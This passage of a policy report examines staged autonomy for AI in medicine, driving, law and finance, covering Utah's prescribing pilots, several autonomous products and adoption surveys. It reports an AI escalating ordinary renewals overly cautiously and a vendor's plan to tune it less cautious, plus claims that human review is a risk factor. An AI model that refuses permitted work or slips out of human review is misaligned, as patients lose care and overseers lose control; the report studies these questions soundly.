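A threshold like that could hold back a good AI. If Doctronic's reviewers agree with each other only about as often as they agree with the AI, another human doctor might fail Legion's test too. Psychiatric renewals may produce less disagreement, particularly since Legion's AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania. Even so, comparing the AI with a measured rate of agreement between doctors would be fairer than picking a round number. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial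 Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish that comparison every quarter, along with the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it.

Nolla was the first company to meet the medical board before getting approval, HealthDay reports, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews. These steps address the board's complaint about consultation, made in its April letter. They don't prove that early contact prevents disputes, because acne creams are also easier to accept. John Whyte of the American Medical Association still doubts that AI can meet the standard for practising medicine on its own.

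The state also changed the contract for Nolla. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's 12 months begin when customers can use the AI. Doctronic's 12 months began at signing, so it lost about two months before launch. Nolla may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it had to submit its terms of service to the state before launch.

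More companies are willing to accept such conditions. By October 8 the state had also approved August AI, for prescription refills, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic floor therapy, but neither had started. Both need written permission to reduce human oversight. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

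This is good evidence that staged permission attracts applicants, at least where the alternative is no permission. It doesn't show whether patients will use AI prescribing, and Utah hasn't yet shown that a pilot can get through all three phases. So far, the state has sped up authorisation much more clearly than it has extended AI autonomy.

### Whether the limits will stretch

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, worries about "scope creep". In a commentary quoted by TechTarget, she argues that once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny the system first received.

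The companies want to expand. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Staged autonomy is meant to allow expansion after good results, and the companies would need the state's written agreement, so neither plan is creep in itself.

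So far the state has mostly tightened Doctronic's limits. It removed two drugs and required each medication group to qualify separately. The agreement bars the company from using its legal relief for services outside the approved proposal. But the Office's director can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, so a later expansion could get less outside review than the original plan. Nolla's contract is a little stricter because every party must sign any amendment.

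Changes inside the software are harder to police than additions to a drug list. After physicians found 31% of escalations overly cautious, Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Based on the five-month figures, recommending renewal in all those cases would raise recommended renewals from 720 to 807 per 1,000 requests. If the looser settings also let through one in ten of the cases that did need a physician, 19 more patients per 1,000 would wrongly get a renewal recommendation.

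Physicians could stop those renewals in phase one, but they would see very few of them in phase three. The 91% agreement rate would also be weaker evidence about the changed AI, a problem the Financial Stability Board raised about updated agents in finance. Doctronic's agreement does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after a software update. Adding that requirement would address much of Mello's concern.

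The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but this is hard to reconcile with the cost of physicians. Once the AI can send renewals itself, Doctronic will save a doctor's time whenever the AI renews a prescription instead of escalating, so the company will have a financial reason to make the AI less cautious. Officials seem aware of this risk. They called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said they were in no rush to reduce it.

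### The unresolved federal question

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot leaves open whether the AI is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether an AI can lawfully prescribe. Nolla's agreement leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

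The federal exemption for advisory software excludes image analysis, so Nolla's AI, which works from photographs of the skin, could count as a medical device even while a physician approves every prescription. Doctronic's AI doesn't analyse images of the patient's body, but its case for the exemption would weaken in phase two, when the AI would start sending renewals to pharmacies itself.

The FDA has not intervened in the pilots so far. In January it declined to take a position on Doctronic and called the matter outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said the agency might keep deferring to the states or might eventually require the companies to comply.

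The FDA's restraint helped the pilots start without a federal review, but relying on it would be risky for a larger business. A company could meet every threshold in its Utah agreement and still have to stop if the agency decided to intervene. Doctronic's founders have discussed similar programmes with other states and are considering seeking a single national approval, which would take longer to get but be harder to lose.

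## What happened to limited and autonomous products after approval

Utah's first AI prescribing pilot is only a year old, which is too new to show how a limited product fares after approval, but some other products have longer records. Since 2018, regulators have permitted software that screens eyes for one disease, signs off normal chest X-rays, drives on certain roads or pursues small debts. Some of it now has many users, and some has hardly any.

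### An eye exam without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but many patients never get the eye check that would catch the damage. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, to do this check in an ordinary clinic. Staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist, with no doctor reading the photographs first.

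The system has a great deal of autonomy, but only over a very small task. It looks for one disease, and a specialist still makes the final diagnosis and treats the patients it flags. In the main trial of 900 patients, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

The maker says it has installed the system in more than 1,000 clinics, but use looks much lower. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023.

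Patients don't seem to be the main obstacle. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which an AI exam raised both screening and follow-up care among young people with diabetes. At least one author is affiliated with the system's maker. An exam during a routine visit saves patients a separate appointment, which may matter more to them than who reads the photographs.

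Payment is a more likely explanation. The American Diabetes Association first supported autonomous AI exams in its 2020 standards of care, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. A dedicated billing code followed in January 2021, almost three years after the FDA's decision. In 2023 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, paid a national rate of $45.75 per exam. If a clinic kept $10 of that after paying for the software and staff time, and examined 200 patients a year, it would need five years to recover the price of a $10,000 camera.

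Liability probably explains less, at least for the clinic, because the maker accepts contractual liability for the system's readings. The first review calls this arrangement exceptional.

### Eye exams and heart scans in the billing records

Billing records allow a rough comparison with AI that assists a doctor. The most heavily billed example in the United States estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and a physician uses the estimate to decide on treatment. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that nearly 100,000 Medicare patients received this analysis from 2018 to 2023. An AI for heart traces reached almost 40,000 patients, and the AI eye exam ranked below it. The eye exam's billing code also covers rival systems, so LumineticsCore's total is lower still.

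The heart analysis had a billing code from June 2018, two and a half years before the eye exam did. The gap narrows when measured per month with a code, to about 1,500 Medicare patients for the heart analysis and fewer than about 1,100 for the eye exam. But the eye exam probably trails by much more as a share of eligible patients, because doctors recommend regular eye checks for nearly everyone with diabetes, a far larger group than the people who need a heart scan.

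The heart analysis was also the most frequently billed use of AI among privately insured patients. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted 14,133 billed uses of AI among about 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023. The heart analysis made up 75% of them, and eye exams and all other uses made up at most 3,558.

Factors other than supervision also contributed to this difference. The FDA first authorised the heart software in 2014, giving it a head start of more than three years. A hospital that scans hearts already owns the scanner, while a primary care clinic may have to buy a camera for the eye exam. Payment differed too, because each regional Medicare contractor set its own price for the heart analysis. A heart specialist orders the analysis to help with a decision they already face, whereas the eye exam adds a new task for a primary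 care clinic.

One large trial can outweigh all these differences. The AI for heart traces got its billing code only in January 2023, but within a year it had passed the eye exam's three-year total. Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial was probably the reason.

The heart analysis is the most successful assistive product, so comparing the eye exam with it is a demanding test. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that only these two products had passed 10,000 insurance claims. Most of the other products with billing codes assist a doctor, and they had fewer claims. Working without a specialist didn't stop the eye exam from becoming one of the most widely billed kinds of medical AI.

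The comparison leaves out a lot of assistive AI, though, because software built into a scanner or a records system often has no separate bill. A hospital can use it every day without it appearing in these counts. The billing codes now classify AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, according to AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. This should make later comparisons easier, but only for AI that someone bills for.

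### Normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, which can report a chest X-ray by itself if it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. A radiologist reads all the others. ChestLink received the CE mark that allows it to be sold in Europe in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* recommends introducing autonomy in stages. First, the software runs on a hospital's old X-rays to estimate how many it could handle. Then it drafts reports on new X-rays while hospital and Oxipit staff monitor them. Finally, it reports normal X-rays alone. In 2022, the company expected this last stage to first be used in early 2023 and to cover about 30% of X-rays on average, according to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*.

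It is unclear how many hospitals have reached the last stage. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses ChestLink in routine check-ups for employees and drivers so that healthy people can go home quickly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. A radiologist may still sign the reports there. Sectra's vendor listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends autonomous reporting for sites that already use a "semi-autonomous workflow", so at least some buyers seem to have stayed at a supervised stage for a while.

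The potential saving may be too small to persuade hospitals to adopt ChestLink quickly. ChestLink would report 33,000 of 110,000 X-rays a year (30%). If a radiologist needs a minute for each normal X-ray, that saves 550 hours, about a third of a full-time job. A hospital with 20,000 chest X-rays a year would save 100 hours, which it would have to weigh against the price of the software and the work of auditing it. The hospital might benefit more from AI that helps radiologists with the other 70% of X-rays, which are more difficult.

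Hospitals may also have wanted better evidence, since ChestLink's CE mark let them remove the radiologist from these cases but gave them little reason to do so. ChestLink already had the mark when Danish researchers tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients, and they noted that nobody had yet described how such software performed in a clinically well-characterised group.

### Why Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot

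Some carmakers have sold both a narrow system that drivers can stop watching and a broad one that they have to watch. The SAE levels distinguish such systems by what the driver must do. At Level 2, the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under its set conditions.

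Mercedes-Benz had an early lead in Level 3. Germany approved the company's system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021 for certain areas and speeds up to 60 km/h, according to The Robot Report, and sales began in May 2022. The California DMV (2023) issued a permit for designated highways on June 8, 2023. The American version worked only below about 40 mph, in daylight and good weather.

Few Americans seem to have wanted Drive Pilot. On April 11, 2024, ten months after the permit, California had 65 equipped cars for sale, and Fortune (2024) found that one of them had since sold. That is a very early count from one state, but Mercedes cited lukewarm demand and high production costs when it left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since admitted that the company moved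 too early.

The limits made the system expensive for what it did. Mercedes had to add a laser sensor, extra cameras and microphones, and backup steering and brakes, and such systems sold for €6,000 to €7,000 in Europe, according to S&P Global (2026). Suppose a commuter pays €6,500, keeps the car for four years and makes 440 trips a year. If every trip includes ten minutes of suitable traffic jam, Drive Pilot frees about 293 hours over the four years, at a cost of about €22 an hour. If only one trip in ten does, each hour costs about €222.

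Some of these limits came from regulators. A UN standard now allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h with automatic lane changes, but each country has to write it into national law, and few have. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes complained about complex, state-by-state certification in the United States. Yet Germany let Drive Pilot go up to 95 km/h, and that wasn't enough to save it. The higher limit may have come too late or still excluded too many trips.

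Mercedes is replacing its Level 3 system with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that helps on highways and in cities, including at junctions and traffic lights. The driver has to keep watching the road and remains responsible. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year while offering hands-off, supervised driving at up to 130 km/h. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 through 2030.

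Driving systems with broad scope and constant supervision have been adopted more widely than narrower systems that don't need constant supervision, and the same companies made both. Liability is a strong alternative explanation. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, but the driver is liable at Level 2, so a company could prefer to sell the supervised version even if customers liked both equally. The maker of the eye exam also accepts liability, which may reassure clinics, but a carmaker that accepts liability for highway crashes has good reason to keep its system's limits tight.

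Mercedes is still working toward driverless cars. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, reports that it plans to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, but Auto.cz says it is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h. Both say Level 4 will reach its production cars after 2030. Mercedes is already working with the Chinese company Momenta on a Level 4 robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026).

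### Waymo's limit by area

Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis without drivers, but only within set areas. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The next month it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five markets, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

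Riders took 1,528,823 driverless trips in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). No other product in this comparison is used nearly as much.

People still help Waymo's cars, but only by exception. In California in the third quarter, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles or four times per 100 rides. This escalation costs far less than a driver in every car, but the need for it grows with every mile, including the 47.9% of miles that the cars drove without a rider.

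Waymo's freeway pause suggests how much a scope limit can reduce use. The company stopped driving on freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. If the pause caused the whole drop, it reduced rides by about 13%. But summer demand may have been weak anyway, and the state approved a much larger service area in mid-August, so the pause and its end probably explain only part of the fall and recovery.

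Drive Pilot and Waymo both had tight limits, and neither needed constant supervision while it drove. Much of the difference in how they fared probably comes from what the user gets. Waymo's car does all the driving on any trip that lies inside its area. Drive Pilot handled only part of a trip, so the owner still had to drive to the motorway, take over when traffic sped up and drive the last few streets home.

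Removing the driver is also worth more in a taxi than in a private car. A taxi company saves the driver's pay, while a private motorist has to be in the car anyway and gains only the chance to read or watch a film. The company can also use a robotaxi's sensors to earn money all day, whereas a private car is parked for most of it.

None of this shows that Waymo makes a profit. Alphabet can afford to run half-empty cars to build a market, and a smaller company with the same permit might have failed. Trying Waymo also costs a customer only a fare, whereas trying Drive Pilot required buying an expensive car.

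### A law firm for small debts

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law as the first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Its software has a narrow job, which is to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letter to the small claims court. It takes a step only if the client approves, and it can't propose case law, where language models often invent sources. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm had to watch claims more closely during the launch, according to the SRA.

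According to the law firm Slaughter and May, clients started more than 600 claims through Garfield in a little over a year, and Garfield says it recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them. Those 600 claims amount to about 50 a month, in a country whose county courts receive well over a million a year. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that the claims ranged from £30 to £10,000.

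On May 14, 2026, Garfield won its first trial. A freelance consultant recovered £7,000 and defeated a counterclaim after paying Garfield about £400 in fees, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. The software prepared four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a human barrister argued the case.

Legal Cheek's report that no lawyer handled the work before trial seems to overstate the AI's independence. Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, had said in April that a lawyer checks any document a language model drafts before it goes out. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, quotes his view that lawyers so rarely change anything that the human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Young hasn't said how many of the changes mattered, and a low rate of changes can also be a sign of rubber-stamping.

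Client approval is a cheap limit for Garfield because the client's review costs the firm nothing. A business owner reading a letter about their own unpaid invoice is well placed to notice a wrong date or amount. They are much less likely to notice a legal mistake, so the lawyer's check and the client's check catch different errors.

Price and a lack of alternatives could explain why people use Garfield just as well as trust could. Few people would hire a solicitor to recover £800, so for many clients the choice is between Garfield and letting the debt go. The £10,000 cap matches the usual ceiling for small claims, so it partly reflects the market Garfield chose. At launch, Garfield was considering small housing disrepair claims next, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, but a year later accounts of the firm still described only debt recovery.

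LawFairy, a newer firm, charges £149 to assess which British visa an applicant can get, using fixed rules rather than generative AI. A lawyer takes part only if the applicant wants one. Thomas dates the firm's authorisation to February 2026, but Legal Futures puts it in 2025. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that LawFairy announced its first completed consumer case in November 2026, though that client still hired a solicitor to take the application forward.

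Conclusive Legal, by contrast, covers commercial and civil litigation in general, and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. It launched on November 24, 2026, so it has no record yet. A typical mid-sized case that goes to trial would cost £12,265 plus the barrister's fees, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). Its cases are larger and harder than Garfield's, so supervision doesn't account for the whole price difference. But if the solicitors' time makes up much of the price, Conclusive will have trouble serving the people who now use Garfield.

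A general commercial practice can still attract customers quickly. One AI-based firm had more than 150 clients in its first six months, according to Rose (2026), *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*. This figure can't be compared directly with Garfield's 600, because one business client may bring far more work than one small claim.

### Narrow scope compared with constant supervision

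Only driving and law have both a narrow product with little supervision and a broad one with a lot. The eye exam and the heart analysis are both narrow, so we can use them to compare autonomous with assistive AI, but not narrow products with broad ones. It is too early to compare results in law. In driving, the result depends on the customer. Supervised systems displaced Drive Pilot in private cars, while Waymo built a large business with driverless taxis.

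A better guide to how these products fared may be how much human work the limit lets the AI replace.

| Product | Human work it replaces | What a person still does | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | A specialist's reading of the photographs | Takes the photographs; treats patients it flags | Over 1,000 clinics, but a small share of diabetic patients |
| ChestLink | Reports on perhaps 30% of chest X-rays | Reads all the others | Number of autonomous users unclear |
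| Drive Pilot | Watching the road in some traffic jams | Drives the rest of the trip | Dropped from new S-Class and EQS models |
| Waymo | A paid driver for the whole trip | Helps about once every 200 miles | 1.5 million California rides in a month |
| Garfield | Most of a solicitor's work on a small debt | Approves steps, checks drafts, argues in court | Over 600 claims in about a year |

Breadth alone doesn't predict the results. The eye exam does only one test, but it can do the whole test during a visit the patient was already making. Drive Pilot could do something harder, but it left its owner with most of the driving. This suggests that an insurer would do better to let the home-contents claims agent settle water-damage claims from start to finish than to let it only read the documents for every kind of claim. The second design is broader, but a handler would still have to open every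 file.

The size of the saving matters too. Freeing a radiologist from a one-minute task is worth little unless there are tens of thousands of such tasks, whereas Waymo saves a driver's wages for every hour on the road. This would also explain why a tight limit hurt Garfield less than it hurt Drive Pilot. Most small creditors have no lawyer to replace, so partial help at a low price is much better than none.

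This explanation fits the cases partly because it was devised after their outcomes were known. Anyone who knows how five products fared can find some feature that separates the successes from the failures. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to rate a new set of products on how much work they replace before learning how many people used them.

Even a consistent pattern would be weak evidence with so few cases. If supervision made no difference to uptake and chance determined which product did better in each of four matched pairs, the same type of product would still do better in all four pairs one time in eight. Evidence from real pairs is even weaker because the products also differ in price, payment, liability, age and the wealth of the company behind them. There are more possible causes than products, so no calculation can separate their effects.

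These products are also famous for being first, growing fast or failing publicly, so they are far from a random sample, and several of the figures come from the companies themselves. All of the products won approval. To learn whether limits help a product get approved, researchers would need regulators to publish every application, including withdrawn ones, with the proposed limits and the date of each decision.

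## How much autonomy firms grant and what they say holds them back

Surveys are a better guide to how an ordinary bank or hospital uses AI than famous products like Waymo, because surveys cover many more firms. British financial regulators have asked firms directly how much their AI decides by itself.

### British finance in 2024 and 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. In 13% of all uses, the AI was "semi-autonomous", meaning it made a range of decisions alone but escalated critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62% of uses as low in materiality, or of little importance to the business, and 16% as high.

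The Bank of England and the FCA published the next edition of their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. By then 86% of 196 firms were using AI, and 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Most of these agents recommend actions that people decide on and carry out. Only 2% of respondents gave agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments.

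The two 2% figures don't show whether autonomy changed between 2024 and 2026, because the first is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms. If every bank let one of its 50 AI systems run by itself, 2% of uses would be autonomous, but 100% of banks would have an autonomous system.

The 2026 figure also rests on very few firms. Most of the detailed findings in The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) come from 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and two per cent of 105 is about two firms. According to the report, the mix of respondents and the questions changed between the surveys. The results therefore show that broad autonomy is rare among the firms that answered, but not whether it is becoming more common.

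Counting firms also hides how concentrated the important systems are. The ten respondents with the most AI had 62% of the high-materiality systems. If one of those ten gave its agents full autonomy, the survey would still count it as one firm. At least in trading, the largest firms don't seem to be doing this. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

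The FCA doesn't prescribe one form of human supervision, so these limits are largely the firms' own choice. Supporters of limits can point out that four-fifths of firms installed agents while withholding authority from them. But the survey doesn't show whether those firms would have installed agents without the limits. If they would have, the limits only reduced what the agents could do for them.

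### Whether regulated industries lag

If regulation severely held AI back, regulated industries might be expected to use it less than others do. The US Census Bureau asks about 1.2 million businesses a year whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers up to May 2025. The later figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026).

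| US sector | Early 2025, AI used to produce goods or services | November 2025 to May 2026, AI used in any business function |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 19.2% | Nearly 40% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 33.9% |
| Health care | 8.3% | About 20% |
| Retail | – | About 14% |
| Transportation | – | Under 10% |
| All firms | – | 19.8% |

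The two columns don't measure growth in AI use, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. A clinic that used AI only to write advertisements could answer "no" before the change and "yes" after it.

On the newer question, finance is well above average, health care is about average, and professional services, which include law firms, are near the top. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) compared five large sectors and found that the share of firms using AI had grown most in finance. Of these regulated sectors, only transportation clearly lags, and regulation isn't needed to explain that. Construction, farming, hotels and restaurants also have rates below 10%, and Garcia Luna attributes the low rates to labour-intensive work.

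British figures show the same pattern. In early 2025, 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). The Bank of England's much higher figure of 75% comes from a small group of regulated firms, including many large banks and insurers, whereas the government's survey includes small businesses.

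Firm size has a similar effect in the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services use AI.

So regulated industries as a whole don't lag, but this is weak evidence that regulation doesn't slow adoption. Banks have digital records and a lot of paperwork, which suit AI, so their adoption could be high even if regulation slows it. If 45% of financial firms would have used AI under lighter rules, the rules have reduced adoption substantially, even though the 34% rate is far above the national average.

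Adoption statistics reveal little about limits on autonomy, because a bank that uses a chatbot to edit its newsletter counts as an AI user, just like one that lets software approve loans. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms using AI apply it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to assist with tasks. Regulation may have little effect on these uses but still hold back AI that prescribes drugs or moves money.

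### Managers who read about regulation

An experiment can get closer to cause than a comparison of industries. In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers at businesses with at least 50 employees. The managers worked in health care, retail or transport. All of them read a short passage about the promise of AI, followed by a second passage that the researchers chose at random:

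- The control group read that managers need to think about strategy, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation.
- A second group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how their AI works and what harm it might do.
- A third group read about the approach of their industry's own federal agency.
- A fourth group read that existing law, such as liability for negligence, already applies to AI.
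- A fifth group read about California's new privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general bill lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%. A reminder of existing law lowered it by at least as much. Lee and colleagues think the reminder made managers worry about how courts would apply old laws to AI.

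Information about an industry's own agency had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that specific rules deter adoption less than general ones, because the three agency passages described very different policies. Managers in health care read that the FDA would examine products before sale, while those in transport read that the road safety agency wanted to remove unnecessary barriers. Averaging across the two mixes the effects of tighter and looser regulation. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' summary of the later journal version, also reports that all four kinds of information lowered intentions to adopt.

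The researchers also asked managers to divide an imaginary AI budget among six purposes. Three of the four kinds of information raised the share for developing an AI strategy by two to three percentage points, from an average of about 15%. Managers took most of this from training staff and buying software. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), describes the strategy spending as including ethical issues. But the original question was about making AI fit the company's overall business strategy, which isn't quite the same as spending on safeguards. Managers who read about regulation did rate safety as more important, but the rating didn't require them to give it any of the budget.

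The experiment is good evidence that thinking about legal duties makes managers more hesitant, but it didn't test limits on AI autonomy. The passages managers read didn't mention requiring a person to approve the AI's actions or restricting the AI to listed tasks. They also didn't mention any offer, like Utah's, of faster permission or protection from liability in return for accepting a limit. The result for existing law might support the case for limits, since some limits reduce uncertainty about blame.

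The study has other weaknesses. The managers were stating intentions in an online survey that took about seven minutes, three years before ChatGPT. A manager who cuts a hypothetical plan from 3.4 processes to 2.9 might still adopt the most valuable ones.

The same design could test the effect of limits directly. Researchers could tell one group of hospital managers that an AI may renew prescriptions only after a doctor approves each one, another that doctors will review a sample afterwards, and a third that there is no set form of review. If each group also read how long the AI's approval had taken, researchers could measure how much delay managers would accept to avoid supervision.

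### What firms say is stopping them

The Bank of England's 2024 survey asked firms to rate constraints on their use of AI as large, medium or small. The last column is the sum of the three ratings.

| Constraint | Large | Any size |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of talent and skills | 25% | 81% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 62% |
| Safety, security and robustness of the AI | 19% | 81% |
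| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 79% |
| Rules on resilience and cyber security | 12% | 51% |
| The FCA's Consumer Duty and conduct rules | 5% | 49% |

None of these is a rule requiring a person to approve what an AI does. Data protection comes closest, because in 2024 British law still restricted most decisions with significant effects that were made solely by software. A third of firms called data protection rules a high burden, but those rules also cover consent, storage and much else. The survey doesn't separate them, so we can't tell how many of these firms had human review in mind.

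Removing one constraint may also change very little. Since 81% of firms named a shortage of talent, at most 19% could have named data protection without also naming talent. A bank that lacks both legal permission and skilled staff won't deploy an AI just because it gets permission. A researcher who compared firms could also find that those naming more constraints used more AI, because the firms that do the most with AI may have run into the most obstacles.

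In Census data analysed by WeWork, 61.6% of American firms that don't use AI said it wasn't applicable to their business, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Garcia Luna reports that about a fifth of firms not planning to use AI have safety concerns, and a similar share don't know enough about what it can do. Some of the firms that see no use for AI may be right, but others may be thinking only of a chatbot and would find an agent useful if it could finish a job on its own.

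Executives' reports also suggest that AI's value has been unclear. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, although 60% expected no effect.

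The survey can't show whether productivity hardly moved because people were still checking everything, as critics of limits could argue, since it didn't compare firms that gave AI more autonomy with firms that gave it less. Shallow use is at least as good an explanation. Over a quarter of the executives never used AI themselves, and the most common use in their firms was generating text. The survey also ended in January 2026, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

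Caution inside firms may matter as much as outside rules. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants supported the Bank's regulatory framework, and that most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Participants said that firms' own risk departments might be delaying AI, partly because these departments lacked expertise and partly because they wanted to be able to prove compliance. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive.

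This makes it hard to separate the effect of regulation from a firm's own choice. A risk officer may demand human approval that no rule requires, only because a supervisor might ask about it later. The setting probably affected the answers too. Firms talking to their regulator have a reason to sound careful and to praise its rules, even when the published summary doesn't name the firms.

The 2026 survey found that firms let agents help with coding, internal work and messages to customers, but keep them away from payments and trades. Either risk or liability could explain this, because a wrong payment is harder to undo than a bad draft and more likely to end in a legal claim. If risk is the real obstacle, firms should loosen control as agents become more reliable, but if liability is, the law or the contract will also have to change. Firms told the British government that they were unsure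 about liability and consent for payments made by agents and worried about fraud, so both obstacles seem to be present there.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Usage records can supplement surveys of what firms say they allow, because they show how closely people supervise AI when they can set the level themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users have to approve each action in advance, but they can turn this off. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent and argues in the same study against laws that would require people to approve every action.

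People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

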